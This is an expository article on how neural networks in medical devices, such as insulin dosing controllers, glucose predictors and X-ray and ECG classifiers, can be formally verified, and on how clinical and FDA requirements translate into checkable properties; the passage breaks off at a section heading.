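# Verifying neural networks in medical devices and clinical decision systems

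## How a neural network is verified, and where medical devices use one

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set, or finding an input that violates it. Much of the early work concerned aircraft, particularly small networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. Verification is also of interest in medicine because some medical networks choose a dose or suggest a diagnosis. Developers usually judge such a network by running it on cases kept back from training and counting the mistakes, which doesn't establish how it behaves on untested inputs. The question for medicine is whether proof can cover those inputs, and for which networks and requirements.

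Medical networks do broadly three jobs. A predictor forecasts a quantity, such as a patient's blood glouse half an hour from now. A dosing network, or controller, takes in readings and outputs a drug dose. A classifier sorts its input into categories, such as X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia, or normal and irregular heartbeats. A dosing error reaches the patient directly, while a forecasting error causes harm only if a person or device acts on the forecast.

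Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of a neural network's possible inputs, even for a small glucose predictor. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained small networks to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead from the previous three hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, recorded every five minutes. The mean error was about 7 mg/dL, roughly the measurement error of the glucose sensor. But three hours of readings and doses make about 72 inputs. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10^72 combinations, so a low average error on a few thousand of them does not limit how large the worst error could be.

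No one can prove that a classifier is simply "correct" either. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that there is no mathematical definition of what it means to recognise a cat in an image, which is why people train networks on examples. The same is true of recognising a tumour. Verification instead checks partial requirements that people can write down, such as that a dose stays under a limit or that a slight change in an image doesn't change the diagnosis.

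### Networks, properties and counterexamples

The simplest networks are feedforward. Numbers pass through layers of units called neurons, with no memory carried from one use to the next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which computes max(0, x), so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum passes through unchanged. A neuron is on, or active, when its sum is positive, and off otherwise. The other operations in a ReLU network are multiplication by fixed weights and addition. The output is therefore a linear function of the input as long as no neuron switches between on and off, and the network as a whole is made up of linear pieces.

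A property, also called a specification, is the statement to prove. It consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. An example is "For every glucose reading from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the dose is at most 2 units." A counterexample is an input from the set for which the network breaks the condition, such as a reading of 310 mg/dL that produces a dose of 2.4 units. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, and if they can show that none exists, the property holds.

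Properties differ in how much of the input space they cover. A dose limit can apply to every reading the sensor can produce. Verification of image classifiers is mostly limited to local robustness, the property that no change of at most ε to one given input alters the predicted class. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model* that such guarantees hold only for small regions around individual points. Other properties compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, can require that more insulin never raise the predicted glucose.

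### One ReLU as four inequalities

One of the easiest kinds of verifier to follow translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Mature commercial solvers exist for these problems, but they do not accept the ReLU function, max(0, x), directly, so each ReLU must be translated.

Write z for the weighted sum that enters the neuron and y for its output. Add a binary variable a, equal to 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and a large constant M. Four constraints then pin down y:

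- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z + M(1 − a)
- y ≤ M·a

If a = 1, the upper limit z + M(1 − a) is z, and since y ≥ z, y must equal z. Because y must also be at least 0, a can be 1 only when z is not negative. If a = 0, the upper limit M·a is 0, and since y is at least 0, y must equal 0. Because y ≥ z, a can be 0 only when z is not positive. In both cases y = max(0, z). Dutta and colleagues use this encoding with the binary variable's values swapped, so that 1 means off.

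The bounds set by the constant M must be large enough never to bind, and otherwise as low as possible, according to *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which applies the method to power grids. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) replaces the single M with a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z for each neuron. The upper limits on y are then z − l(1 − a) and u·a.

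The whole verification question becomes a single MILP made up of one set of constraints per neuron, the linear equations linking the layers, the input set and the negated condition. The binary variables make it hard to solve. If the bounds show that a neuron's z stays positive over the whole input set, the neuron is always on and its binary variable a is 1. If z stays negative, a is 0. If z can take either sign, the solver may have to try both values of a, so n undecided neurons allow up to 2^n combinations. That is 65,536 for 16 neurons and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) cite NP-completeness in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* as one of the obstacles to handling very large networks.

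In practice, solvers use a procedure called branch and bound to try to avoid checking most of the combinations. The solver first relaxes the problem by letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. The result is a bound on the true optimum. If that bound proves the property, the solver stops. Otherwise, it picks an undecided neuron, creates one subproblem with the neuron on and another with it off, and repeats the procedure in each.

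*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) also used splitting, but inside a different kind of solver, one that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. *Reluplex* keeps a provisional value for every variable, even while some constraints fail, and repairs the violations one at a time. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a split on a neuron as producing two new problems, one for each phase of the ReLU. *Reluplex* handled networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could.

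### A dosing network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows all of this at work. Let g be the glucose reading in mg/dL, anywhere from 40 to 400, and let

dose = ReLU(0.02g − 2) − ReLU(0.02g − 4).

This is an illustration, not a clinical rule. The network has two hidden neurons and outputs one neuron's value minus the other's. The property to verify is that the dose never exceeds 2 units.

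The check that takes the least computation passes intervals through the network. As g runs from 40 to 400, the sum 0.02g − 2 runs from −1.2 to 6, so its ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 6. The sum 0.02g − 4 runs from −3.2 to 4, so its ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 4. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a dose in [−4, 6]. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it allows a dose of 6 units and even a negative dose. To reach 6, the network would need a reading of 400 in the first neuron and a reading of 200 or less in the second. Both neurons receive the same g, but interval arithmetic discards that connection.

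Splitting on whether each ReLU is active restores it.

| ReLU(0.02g − 2) | ReLU(0.02g − 4) | Glucose (mg/dL) | Dose (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 40 to 100 | 0 |
| on | off | 100 to 200 | 0.02g − 2, at most 2 |
| on | on | 200 to 400 | (0.02g − 2) − (0.02g − 4) = 2 |
| off | on | none | impossible |

Within each row the network is linear, so its largest value is at an end of the interval, and the dose never exceeds 2 units in any row. The rows cover every reading from 40 to 400, so the property is proved for all of them, including the infinitely many between the whole numbers a tester might try. If the limit had been 1.5 units, the same search would have found a counterexample, such as g = 200, where the dose is 2 units.

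A branch-and-bound solver does not need the full table. With the bounds l and u from the interval step, the relaxed problem gives a maximum dose of about 2.67 units, which is much lower than 6 but still too high. One split, on the neuron that receives 0.02g − 2, completes the proof. If that neuron is off, the dose cannot be positive, and if it is on, the dose is 0.02g − 2 minus an output that is at least 0.02g − 4, so the dose is at most 2.

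In the toy example, setting M = 1,000 for both neurons lets the relaxed problem reach a dose of 501 units, so the first bound is uninformative and the proof depends entirely on the splits. An M that is too small is worse because it excludes valid inputs. With M = 3 in the constraints for ReLU(0.02g − 2), the output cannot exceed 3, so the constraints rule out every reading above 250 mg/dL. The solver then proves the property only for readings from 40 to 250, though it appears to have proved it for 40 to 400.

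### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier always either proves the property or returns a counterexample, given enough time. The MILP method is complete for ReLU networks, and so is any method that keeps splitting until no neuron is undecided. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property because its bounds are too loose. For example, the property of the toy network is true, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 6, which is too loose to prove it, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Albarghouthi makes much the same distinction between constraint-based and abstraction-based methods. When an incomplete verifier does prove a property, the proof is as valid as one from a complete verifier.

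Incomplete verifiers are attractive because they are fast, and the best current tools combine them with complete ones. These tools compute fast bounds on a graphics processor and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's annual contest, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These included all 186 on the collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu, 300 neurons each) and all 18 on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tool settled 80% of the problems on two mid-sized image classifiers, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 38 of 60 problems that a contributor had chosen to range in difficulty up to very hard.

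Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Some problems on the 138-million-parameter network allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. Small changes to every pixel of a modest network's input can leave thousands undecided. The same contest included SuperSimple, a tool kept simple by design, which looks for counterexamples and then tries bounds without splitting. It settled 1,551 problems, just under half. Each problem on the collision-avoidance networks had a limit of 116 seconds. The original runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

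By this measure a glucose predictor with 16 neurons is tiny, and its size alone should not stop a complete verifier. The contest problems closest to medicine involve two small sentence classifiers, one of them trained on medical questions put to chatbots, to catch requests that could lead to harmful advice. In each problem, the verifier must determine whether every point in a box around the paraphrases of one sentence gets the same label. The top tools settled all 1,080 problems for the two classifiers, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Most of the problems had counterexamples even though the networks had been trained to be robust on exactly such boxes, so a network that is easy to verify is not necessarily safe.

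A proof in a safety file can still be wrong, because verifiers have bugs and because devices round numbers. Ladner and colleagues record one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" comes with nothing to re-run, so the organisers want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while a device computes with finite precision, and an input very close to the limit can fall on either side depending on the software that runs the network. For a dose limit, adding a small safety margin to the property is a sensible remedy.

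### The network alone and the closed loop

The proofs so far cover only a network's output for a given input, and the toy network passed. If a pump runs that network every five minutes and a patient's glucose sits at 250 mg/dL after a meal, the network orders 2 units of insulin. Five minutes later glucose is still 250 because the insulin has not begun to work, so the network orders 2 more. After an hour it has ordered 24 units, a large part of a whole day's insulin for many adults, even though each dose was within the proved limit.

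To rule this out, a proof has to cover the closed loop, meaning the controller, the patient and the sensor acting on one another over time. In diabetes, this loop is called an artificial pancreas, or automated insulin delivery. It treats type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets many tissues take glucose from the blood. A glucose sensor under the skin takes readings at short intervals, a control algorithm sets a dose, and a pump infuses it under the skin. The algorithm need not be a neural network; the Medtronic 670G, an early commercial system, used a classical feedback formula. Most designs are "hybrid", meaning they adjust the background insulin but still depend on the user to announce meals.

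Glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the usual score is time in range, the share of time it does so. Levels above 180 damage the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over years. Levels below 70, called hypoglycaemia, can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death much sooner. An insulin controller that gives too much is therefore more dangerous than one that gives too little.

Insulin acts slowly, so it is easy to give too much. According to Dutta and colleagues, infused insulin takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the blood, has its peak effect at about 75 minutes and can keep acting for up to four hours. At one dose every five minutes, the toy network would order four to six doses, or 8 to 12 units, before the first had started to act. In *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Kushner, Bequette and colleagues compare the pump to a car with no brake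 and an accelerator that responds late and then stays down for hours.

An ordinary insulin pump cannot remove insulin from the body. After an overdose, it can only stop and wait for the liver to release glucose into the blood. The body counters insulin with a second hormone, glucagon, which an insulin-only system does not deliver. If the pump stops an hour after an overdose, most of the excess insulin is still acting or has yet to act, and the patient needs to eat or drink sugar, which someone asleep may not do. A useful safety property therefore has to cover the period after a dose, which requires some model of how the patient's body will respond.

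A patient model is a set of equations, or sometimes another neural network, that computes future glucose from present glucose, insulin and food. A closed-loop verifier starts from a set of possible initial states and works out, step by step, every state the combined system could reach. Sasaki and colleagues run a yearly comparison of tools for this task. Its 12 test problems involve cars, pendulums, aircraft and spacecraft, none of them medical, and the controllers are small, in one case five layers of 20 neurons. The tools still struggle at times, because each step slightly overestimates the set of reachable states and the error carries into the next step. On a spacecraft-docking problem of 40 one-second steps, simulated runs looked stable, but the set that one tool, CORA, computed grew too large to prove anything. Insulin acts for three to five hours, so covering that period in five-minute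 steps would take 36 to 60 steps of a patient model.

Models of the patient's body range from crude to detailed. Richard Bergman's 1979 "minimal model" has three state variables. It treats glucose and insulin as entering the bloodstream directly and leaves out the glucose that the liver makes. A later model by Chiara Dalla Man and co-workers has ten state variables and more than 40 parameters to set for each person. Some of those parameters may drift over time, and some of the variables can't be measured without radioactive tracers, while most patients can supply only noisy glucose readings and a pump log.

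A patient simulator is a program that runs such a model, usually with many sets of parameters, each representing one virtual patient. Developers connect their controller to it, simulate meals, and track the virtual patients' glucose. The best known is the UVA-Padova simulator, which is built on the Dalla Man equations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts this simulator in place of animal trials at the preclinical stage. Simulation is inexpensive and harms nobody, but it again tests only a sample of the possible patients and meals, however many runs a team does.

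Dutta and colleagues show that a guarantee about a network may not hold for the patient. They trained separate networks to produce average, low and high glucose forecasts, then used the MILP encoding to choose insulin doses that kept the low forecast out of hypoglycaemia and the high one below the danger level. The encoding enforced these limits on the networks' outputs exactly, wherever a solution existed. Across 2,580 simulated runs with sensor dropouts and unannounced meals, time in range averaged 73.2%, and hypoglycaemia still occurred at a rate of 2%. In some runs, the simulated patient was a second neural network trained on the same data.

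Unlike simulation, a closed-loop proof covers every patient and every meal within the ranges its model allows. Those ranges are assumptions, and if they are too wide, the computed set of glucose levels will include dangerous ones and no controller will pass. If they are too narrow, the proof will succeed but leave out someone who eats 130 grams of carbohydrate without entering it in the pump.

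## What clinicians and regulators require, written as checkable properties

Clinicians and regulators largely choose which properties of a medical device need to be proved, and they state them as percentages, duties and judgements. Some of these statements can be written as a formula almost word for word. Others lose part of their meaning when formalized, or cannot be written as a formula at all.

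### Glucose targets for patients

Insulin treatment has the clearest numerical targets. *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) gives the targets that an international panel of physicians, researchers and people with diabetes agreed on for anyone who wears a glucose sensor.

| Group | Target range (mg/dL) | Time in range | Time below range | Time below 54 mg/dL |
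|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults, type 1 or type 2 | 70–180 | over 70% | under 4% | under 1% |
| Older or high-risk patients | 70–180 | over 50% | under 1% | no separate target |
| Pregnancy, type 1 | 63–140 | over 70% | under 4% | under 1% |

The panel's first priority was reducing time below range. For older and high-risk patients, it accepted more high glucose in exchange for fewer lows. In pregnancy, when glucose naturally runs lower, a reading of 150 mg/dL counts as too high. A property with one fixed pair of glucose limits would therefore be wrong for some patients.

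These are treatment goals, not safety limits. The panel chose them partly because people with type 1 diabetes could reach them on hybrid closed-loop systems. It acknowledged that no long-term trial had shown how well sensor measures predict complications. Its main evidence included a reanalysis of an older trial, in which each 10% reduction in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, summarises later sensor data linking time below range to severe hypoglycaemia, which supports the 4% limit.

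The panel recommended judging the percentages over 14 days. At one reading every five minutes, that is 4,032 readings, of which up to 161 may fall below 70 mg/dL and up to 40 below 54 mg/dL. The targets don't limit how those readings may cluster, so someone could spend three hours in one night below 54 mg/dL, which is dangerous, and still meet every target.

### The FDA's rule for insulin controllers

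The US rule for insulin controllers contains no glucose limit. The FDA wrote it after Tandem Diabetes Care applied in 2019 to sell Control-IQ, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and published the full text in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The rule puts these controllers in class II, the middle of three risk classes, if the maker meets a list of conditions called special controls. It is section 862.1356 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the government's continuously updated edition, eCFR's *Clinical Chemistry Test Systems*, still listed it in July 2026. The wording on the consultancy Innolitics' page, *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller*, is unchanged from 2022.

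The main performance requirement is to supply clinical data that represent how the device performs in realistic use by its intended users. The data must show performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", a phrase that occurs ten times in the special controls. This lets the agency judge each device individually, but it also means the rule gives no dose or glucose limit for a verifier to check.

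Some of the other duties come closer to a property:

- The controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds.
- Therapy must stay safe when the link to the sensor or pump fails, and when it returns.
- The controller may take glucose readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
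- The maker must trace every hazard to a control and show that each control works in the final design.

An engineer and a clinician have to agree on what "safe" means in the first two duties before anyone can prove that a system meets them. If the sensor signal disappears, stopping all insulin prevents an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who goes too long without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Switching to a preset background dose avoids that, but risks hypoglycaemia if glucose is already dropping.

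The FDA lists clinical data, software validation, user training and labelling as the remedies for the risk it calls "inappropriate drug delivery". It does not ask for a mathematical proof or rule one out. It also bars use of the device in children unless clinical data or other information show that it is safe for them.

One narrower type of device already has a definition that is nearly a specification. The FDA's *Product Classification* describes an "insulin suspend" controller as pausing and resuming insulin according to specified thresholds and the incoming glucose level. Once the maker sets the thresholds, the definition becomes a rule about inputs and outputs.

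### Requirements for the controller

Engineers have tried to fill the gap between the clinical targets and the FDA's general duties. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, drew up a list from the diabetes literature. They needed it for an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a stated use. The top requirement is to calculate accurately both the basal dose, which is the slow background supply, and the bolus, the larger dose for a meal or a high reading. They break it down into ten more specific ones:

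1. Determine an output every few minutes.
2. Stop dosing once the pump has delivered a maximum amount.
3. Suspend dosing if the actual or predicted sensor reading falls below a threshold.
4. Interrupt in a safe way if trustworthy control is not guaranteed.
5. Do not let glucose stay below a low threshold for more than a set number of minutes.
6. Do not let it stay above a high threshold for more than a set time after a bolus.
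7. Do not let it stay above that threshold for more than a set time in general.
8. Keep glucose always above 70 and below 180 mg/dL.
9. Infuse additional insulin while glucose is below a target level.
10. Keep glucose on waking below a set value.

Bagheri and colleagues leave most of the numbers as letters because the right values depend on the patient or the population. They concluded from their verification run on a glucose predictor that choosing these values requires physicians.

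Requirement 8 is the only one with both limits filled in, and no controller is likely to meet it. Even the consensus targets allow most adults almost an hour a day below 70. Kushner and colleagues explain that a meal, exercise or a sensor fault can push glucose past a limit before the controller can sense the change and act, and that today's insulins work too slowly to make up for the delay. A verifier would return a counterexample for every controller, good or bad, so the result would not help anyone choose between them.

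Requirement 9 appears to be a mistake. Insulin lowers glucose, so a controller should add insulin when glucose is above the target. A doctor would correct the sentence without noticing, but a verifier would check it as written and report a violation if the network safely withheld insulin at a low reading.

In the same paper, one requirement changed when it was written as a formula. Two of the requirements for the predictor are that insulin takes time to act on glucose, and that the concentration of insulin in the blood peaks after a particular time. Bagheri and colleagues give both the same formula: after a large enough insulin dose, the predicted glucose must lie outside 70 to 180 mg/dL until the last step of the forecast, when it must lie inside that range. Their network has no output for insulin in the blood, so no formula about the network could express the second requirement.

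### Requirements for classifiers of images and heartbeats

The usual measures for a diagnostic classifier are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. Both depend on a reference standard, the answer that evaluators accept as true for each case.

RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook from a society of regulatory professionals, gives the figures that the FDA weighed for BriefCase, a tool that flags chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). The test set had 619 X-rays, 139 with the condition and 480 without. Sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity 90.8%, or 8 missed cases and 44 false alarms. The software raised 175 alarms in total, and 75% of them were right. In a hospital where only one X-ray in 100 shows a pneumothorax, the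 same sensitivity and specificity would make about 9% of the alarms right. Because this percentage depends on how common the condition is, it can't be proved from the network's weights alone.

Calibration matters wherever a clinician acts on a probability. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease. Calibration depends on the patients, so a network calibrated in a specialist clinic may overstate the risk in general practice.

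A good average can also hide a poor result in one group of patients or on one make of scanner, and small numbers make that hard to detect. If a tenth of the 139 positive X-rays had come from one machine, sensitivity on that machine would rest on about 14 images, and with one miss the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 66% to almost 100%. For software that helps to characterise possible cancers, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, AGORA's summary of the FDA rule, lists a requirement that the label name the compatible imaging hardware and protocols. This shows a hospital which scanners the maker supports, but not the sensitivity on each one.

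The regulation reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use* requires makers of over-the-counter electrocardiogram (ECG) software to report sensitivity and either specificity or positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Its list of clinical performance tests sets no minimum for any of these measures.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) also publishes a test standard, EC57, for algorithms that detect disturbances of heart rhythm. The current edition, AAMI (2012), which the association reaffirmed in 2020, specifies how to test these algorithms and report the results. It emphasises results for each recording separately, so that good results on one patient with thousands of easy beats cannot hide errors on another. According to *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and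 colleagues, 2025), the standard sorts 15 types of heartbeat into five groups: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an early beat from above the main pumping chambers), ventricular ectopic (an abnormal beat from those chambers), fusion and unknown. It recommends leaving out stretches of ventricular flutter or fibrillation and patients with pacemakers.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on such data. The most widely used database, MIT-BIH, has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients. Without the pacemaker recordings, it has 100,733 beats, 90,125 of them in the normal group, so a program that called every beat normal would be 89% accurate.

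EC57 does not specify how to divide patients between training and testing. If both sets include beats from the same patient, a network can learn that person's heartbeat instead of the signs of disease. Silva and colleagues list one convolutional network whose accuracy fell from 99.5% with mixed patients to 88.3% with separate ones, while its positive predictive value fell from 98.8% to 48.3%. Of the 122 papers they reviewed, 68 followed the AAMI recommendations and only 37 kept patients separate. Even the customary split of MIT-BIH puts two recordings of the same person in different sets.

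### Four classes of property

These requirements fall into four classes, according to what a proof would have to cover.

| Class | Example | What a proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision | "No insulin when the reading is below 70" | The network alone, for one use |
| Closed loop over time | "Glucose never stays below 54 for more than 15 minutes" | Controller, patient and sensor together, for hours |
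| Population | "The software flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs" | The patients it will meet, and how common each kind is |
| No formal definition | "This scan shows cancer" | Nothing, until someone supplies a definition |

Three of Bagheri and colleagues' ten requirements concern single decisions: the cap on total insulin, the suspension at low glucose and the rule on additional insulin. The cap belongs in this group only if the network's inputs include the amount already delivered. The five requirements that limit glucose itself concern the closed loop. The requirement to produce an output on time calls for ordinary software checks, since timing depends on the processor and the scheduler. The remaining requirement, "Interrupt in a safe way if trustworthy control is not guaranteed", has no formal definition, but an engineer could give it one, for instance by listing the sensor faults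 that count as a loss of trustworthy control.

The consensus glucose targets are harder to classify. For one patient, "under 4% of readings below 70" is a formal statement about 4,032 consecutive readings. A closed-loop proof would have to follow the patient model through all of them, and one tool failed within 40 steps on the spacecraft example. The proof would also have to hold for the worst fortnight that the assumptions allow, whereas the panel meant the target for an ordinary one. In practice, trials report the average over their participants, which is a population property.

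Kushner and colleagues use the term "usage scenario" for the assumed limits on what the patient does. In one scenario, the patient eats a first meal of 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate within the first hour and a second meal of up to 40 grams three to five hours after the start. The patient takes insulin for each meal within 15 minutes of eating, and the sensor error is at most 20 mg/dL.

A population property can also be stated precisely in mathematical terms, but it refers to a distribution of future patients that nobody can write down. Running BriefCase on the 619 X-rays shows exactly how it performs on those images. Estimating its performance on next year's patients requires statistical inference, with a confidence interval, and a verifier cannot replace that inference.

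The claim "this scan shows cancer" can't be checked from the image alone, because its truth depends on the tissue, and two patients with near-identical scans may have different diseases. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* warns makers of diagnostic software that establishing the truth may take a pathology report or long-term follow-up. Under the FDA rule in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the software helps characterise a lesion and the clinical user makes the diagnosis.

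### One clinical sentence as a formula

The toy dosing network from the previous section shows what happens to a sentence on its way to a verifier. Take "suspend dosing if the reading falls below 70". With g for the glucose reading and dose(g) for the network's output, the property is

for every g with 40 ≤ g < 70, dose(g) = 0.

At a reading of 70, the inputs to the two neurons are 0.02 × 70 − 2 = −0.6 and 0.02 × 70 − 4 = −2.6. Lower readings make both inputs more negative, so both neurons are off throughout the range and the dose is 0. Interval arithmetic is enough to complete the proof. The dose is also 0 for every other reading up to 100.

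The clinician's requirement is about the patient's actual blood glucose, but g is the sensor reading. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 20 mg/dL, the property becomes "for every true glucose b below 70 and every error e between −20 and 20, dose(b + e) = 0". This still holds, because the reading stays below 90. It fails once the error can exceed 30. For example, with a true glucose of 69 and an error of 36, the sensor shows 105 and the network orders 0.1 units.

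Bagheri and colleagues' requirement also covers predicted readings, and the toy network can't meet that part. Suppose two patients are both at 120 mg/dL, one rising and the other falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. The second will be at 60 in half an hour if nothing changes, so the pump should stop. But the network outputs 0.4 units for both, because its only input is the current reading. Without the trend as an input, nobody can write this part of the requirement as a property of the network.

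The sentence also leaves open when insulin may start again. Kushner and colleagues give a fuller version: whenever glucose falls below 70, the pump must shut off and stay off until glucose has risen above 70 and remained there for at least 10 minutes. They write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time, with operators such as "always" and "until". In words, their formula reads

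always: if glucose ≤ 70, then (insulin = 0) until (glucose > 70 throughout the next 10 minutes).

This formula differs slightly from the English rule. In the standard definition, "until" lets the pump restart as soon as the condition after it becomes true. Because that condition covers the *next* 10 minutes, the pump may restart at the beginning of the waiting period instead of the end. Suppose the readings are 69, 105, 110 and 115, five minutes apart, and glucose then stays high. The toy network orders 0.1 units at 105. This satisfies the formula, but a nurse who read the English sentence would object that the 10 minutes had only begun. Replacing "the next 10 minutes" with "the past 10 minutes" fixes the problem and also gives the controller a condition it can check without future readings.

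Even the repaired formula covers only what the pump does from now on. Insulin delivered earlier keeps acting, so a patient can have hypoglycaemia even if the network obeys the suspension rule at every reading.

### What local robustness covers

Local robustness belongs to the single-decision class but covers only a small part of it, because it does not require the original answer to be correct. A classifier that calls every scan healthy is robust at every image for every ε, but it misses every tumour.

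Among the regulators' requirements, repeatability is the closest to robustness. In an August 2025 rule on measuring liver iron from images, reproduced by eCFR, the FDA asks for tests of bias, precision, repeatability and reproducibility. A robustness proof covers variation caused by small numerical noise between two images. It usually doesn't cover other sources of variation, such as a patient lying differently the second time or a scanner using other settings, because those change many pixels at once and by more than ε.

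Local robustness gives no protection in the closed loop. The toy network orders 2 units at every reading from 200 to 400, so its output at 250 is locally robust by a wide margin. But repeating that dose every five minutes adds up to 24 units in an hour.

Verification helps a little with properties defined over a population of patients. Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under small changes to the input. This figure combines a proof about each image with a count over a sample, so it applies only to the hospitals, scanners and patients in the test set, and it does not measure calibration.

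Where no formal definition of a condition exists, a robustness proof has to rely on a label from a person or a biopsy. For any of the 8 X-rays on which BriefCase missed a pneumothorax, a successful proof would show that the software still misses it under every small change to the image.

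## Proofs and counterexamples for networks that predict blood glucose

Insulin lowers blood glucose, but a network trained on patients' records can easily learn the opposite. Most people with type 1 diabetes take an insulin bolus just before they eat. The meal raises their glucose first, and the fall from the insulin shows up only 60 to 120 minutes later. Meals are hard to record reliably, so many predictors have no meal input. Their training data therefore contain large insulin doses followed by rising glucose, and training fits the weights to that pattern.

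*Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) describes this problem and its danger: if a network's forecast rises with insulin, a controller that relies on it could treat low glucose with more insulin. Data from automated pumps can cause a similar error. The pumps deliver more insulin when glucose is already climbing (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026, *PMB-NN*), so high doses and high later readings go together even without a meal.

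A network that learns to predict a rise in glucose after a bolus will often be correct, because a bolus in the log is good evidence of a meal. The learned pattern fails when someone uses the network to compare doses, because adding insulin to the plan does not add a meal. Average error on past records cannot reveal this failure, since each record contains only the dose the person took.

### δ-monotonicity

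For a smooth function, "more insulin never raises the forecast" means that the slope of the forecast with respect to each insulin input is never positive. A ReLU network has no slope at the corners where its neurons switch on or off, so Kushner and colleagues compare pairs of inputs instead of slopes.

Let F be the function that the network computes, D the set of allowed inputs, and xⱼ the insulin input under test. F is δ-monotonically decreasing in xⱼ if, for every input in D and every increase s between 0 and δ that stays inside D,

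F(x₁, …, xⱼ + s, …, xₙ) ≤ F(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ).

They set δ to 0.1 units, the upper end of what a pump delivers as background insulin in five minutes. Small steps are enough because they add up. If the dose can take any value from 0 to 5 units while the other inputs stay fixed, 50 steps of 0.1 units cover that range. No step raises the forecast, so raising the dose from 0 to 5 units doesn't either. The argument fails only if the allowed doses have a gap wider than δ.

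The definition permits equality, so a network that ignores insulin satisfies it, as does a forecast that glucose in an hour will equal glucose now.

### Two copies of the same network

The check itself uses a construction that Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models*, had presented in a short conference paper. It places two identical copies of the trained network side by side. Both receive the same glucose history and the same insulin history, except that at one position the second copy receives ε more insulin, with ε between 0 and δ. The output of the combined network is the difference

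z = F(x₁, …, xⱼ + ε, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ).

A solver then looks for the largest possible z. If the maximum is zero or less, extra insulin cannot raise the forecast for any allowed history, and the property is proved. If the maximum is positive, the solver returns the two histories as a counterexample.

Kushner and colleagues translated the double network into a mixed-integer linear program, with the kind of encoding that the first section applied to a single ReLU. Their networks take seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, covering the past 30 minutes, and forecast glucose 60 minutes ahead. They ran the check separately for each of the seven insulin positions under these limits:

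- Every glucose reading lies between 40 and 400 mg/dL.
- Two consecutive readings differ by at most 25 mg/dL.
- The dose under test lies between 0 and 5 units.
- The other six doses lie between 0 and 0.1 units, because two large doses within half an hour are unusual.

With 16 hidden neurons per copy, the program needs 32 binary variables, which makes it a small problem for a modern solver.

### Three networks with almost the same error

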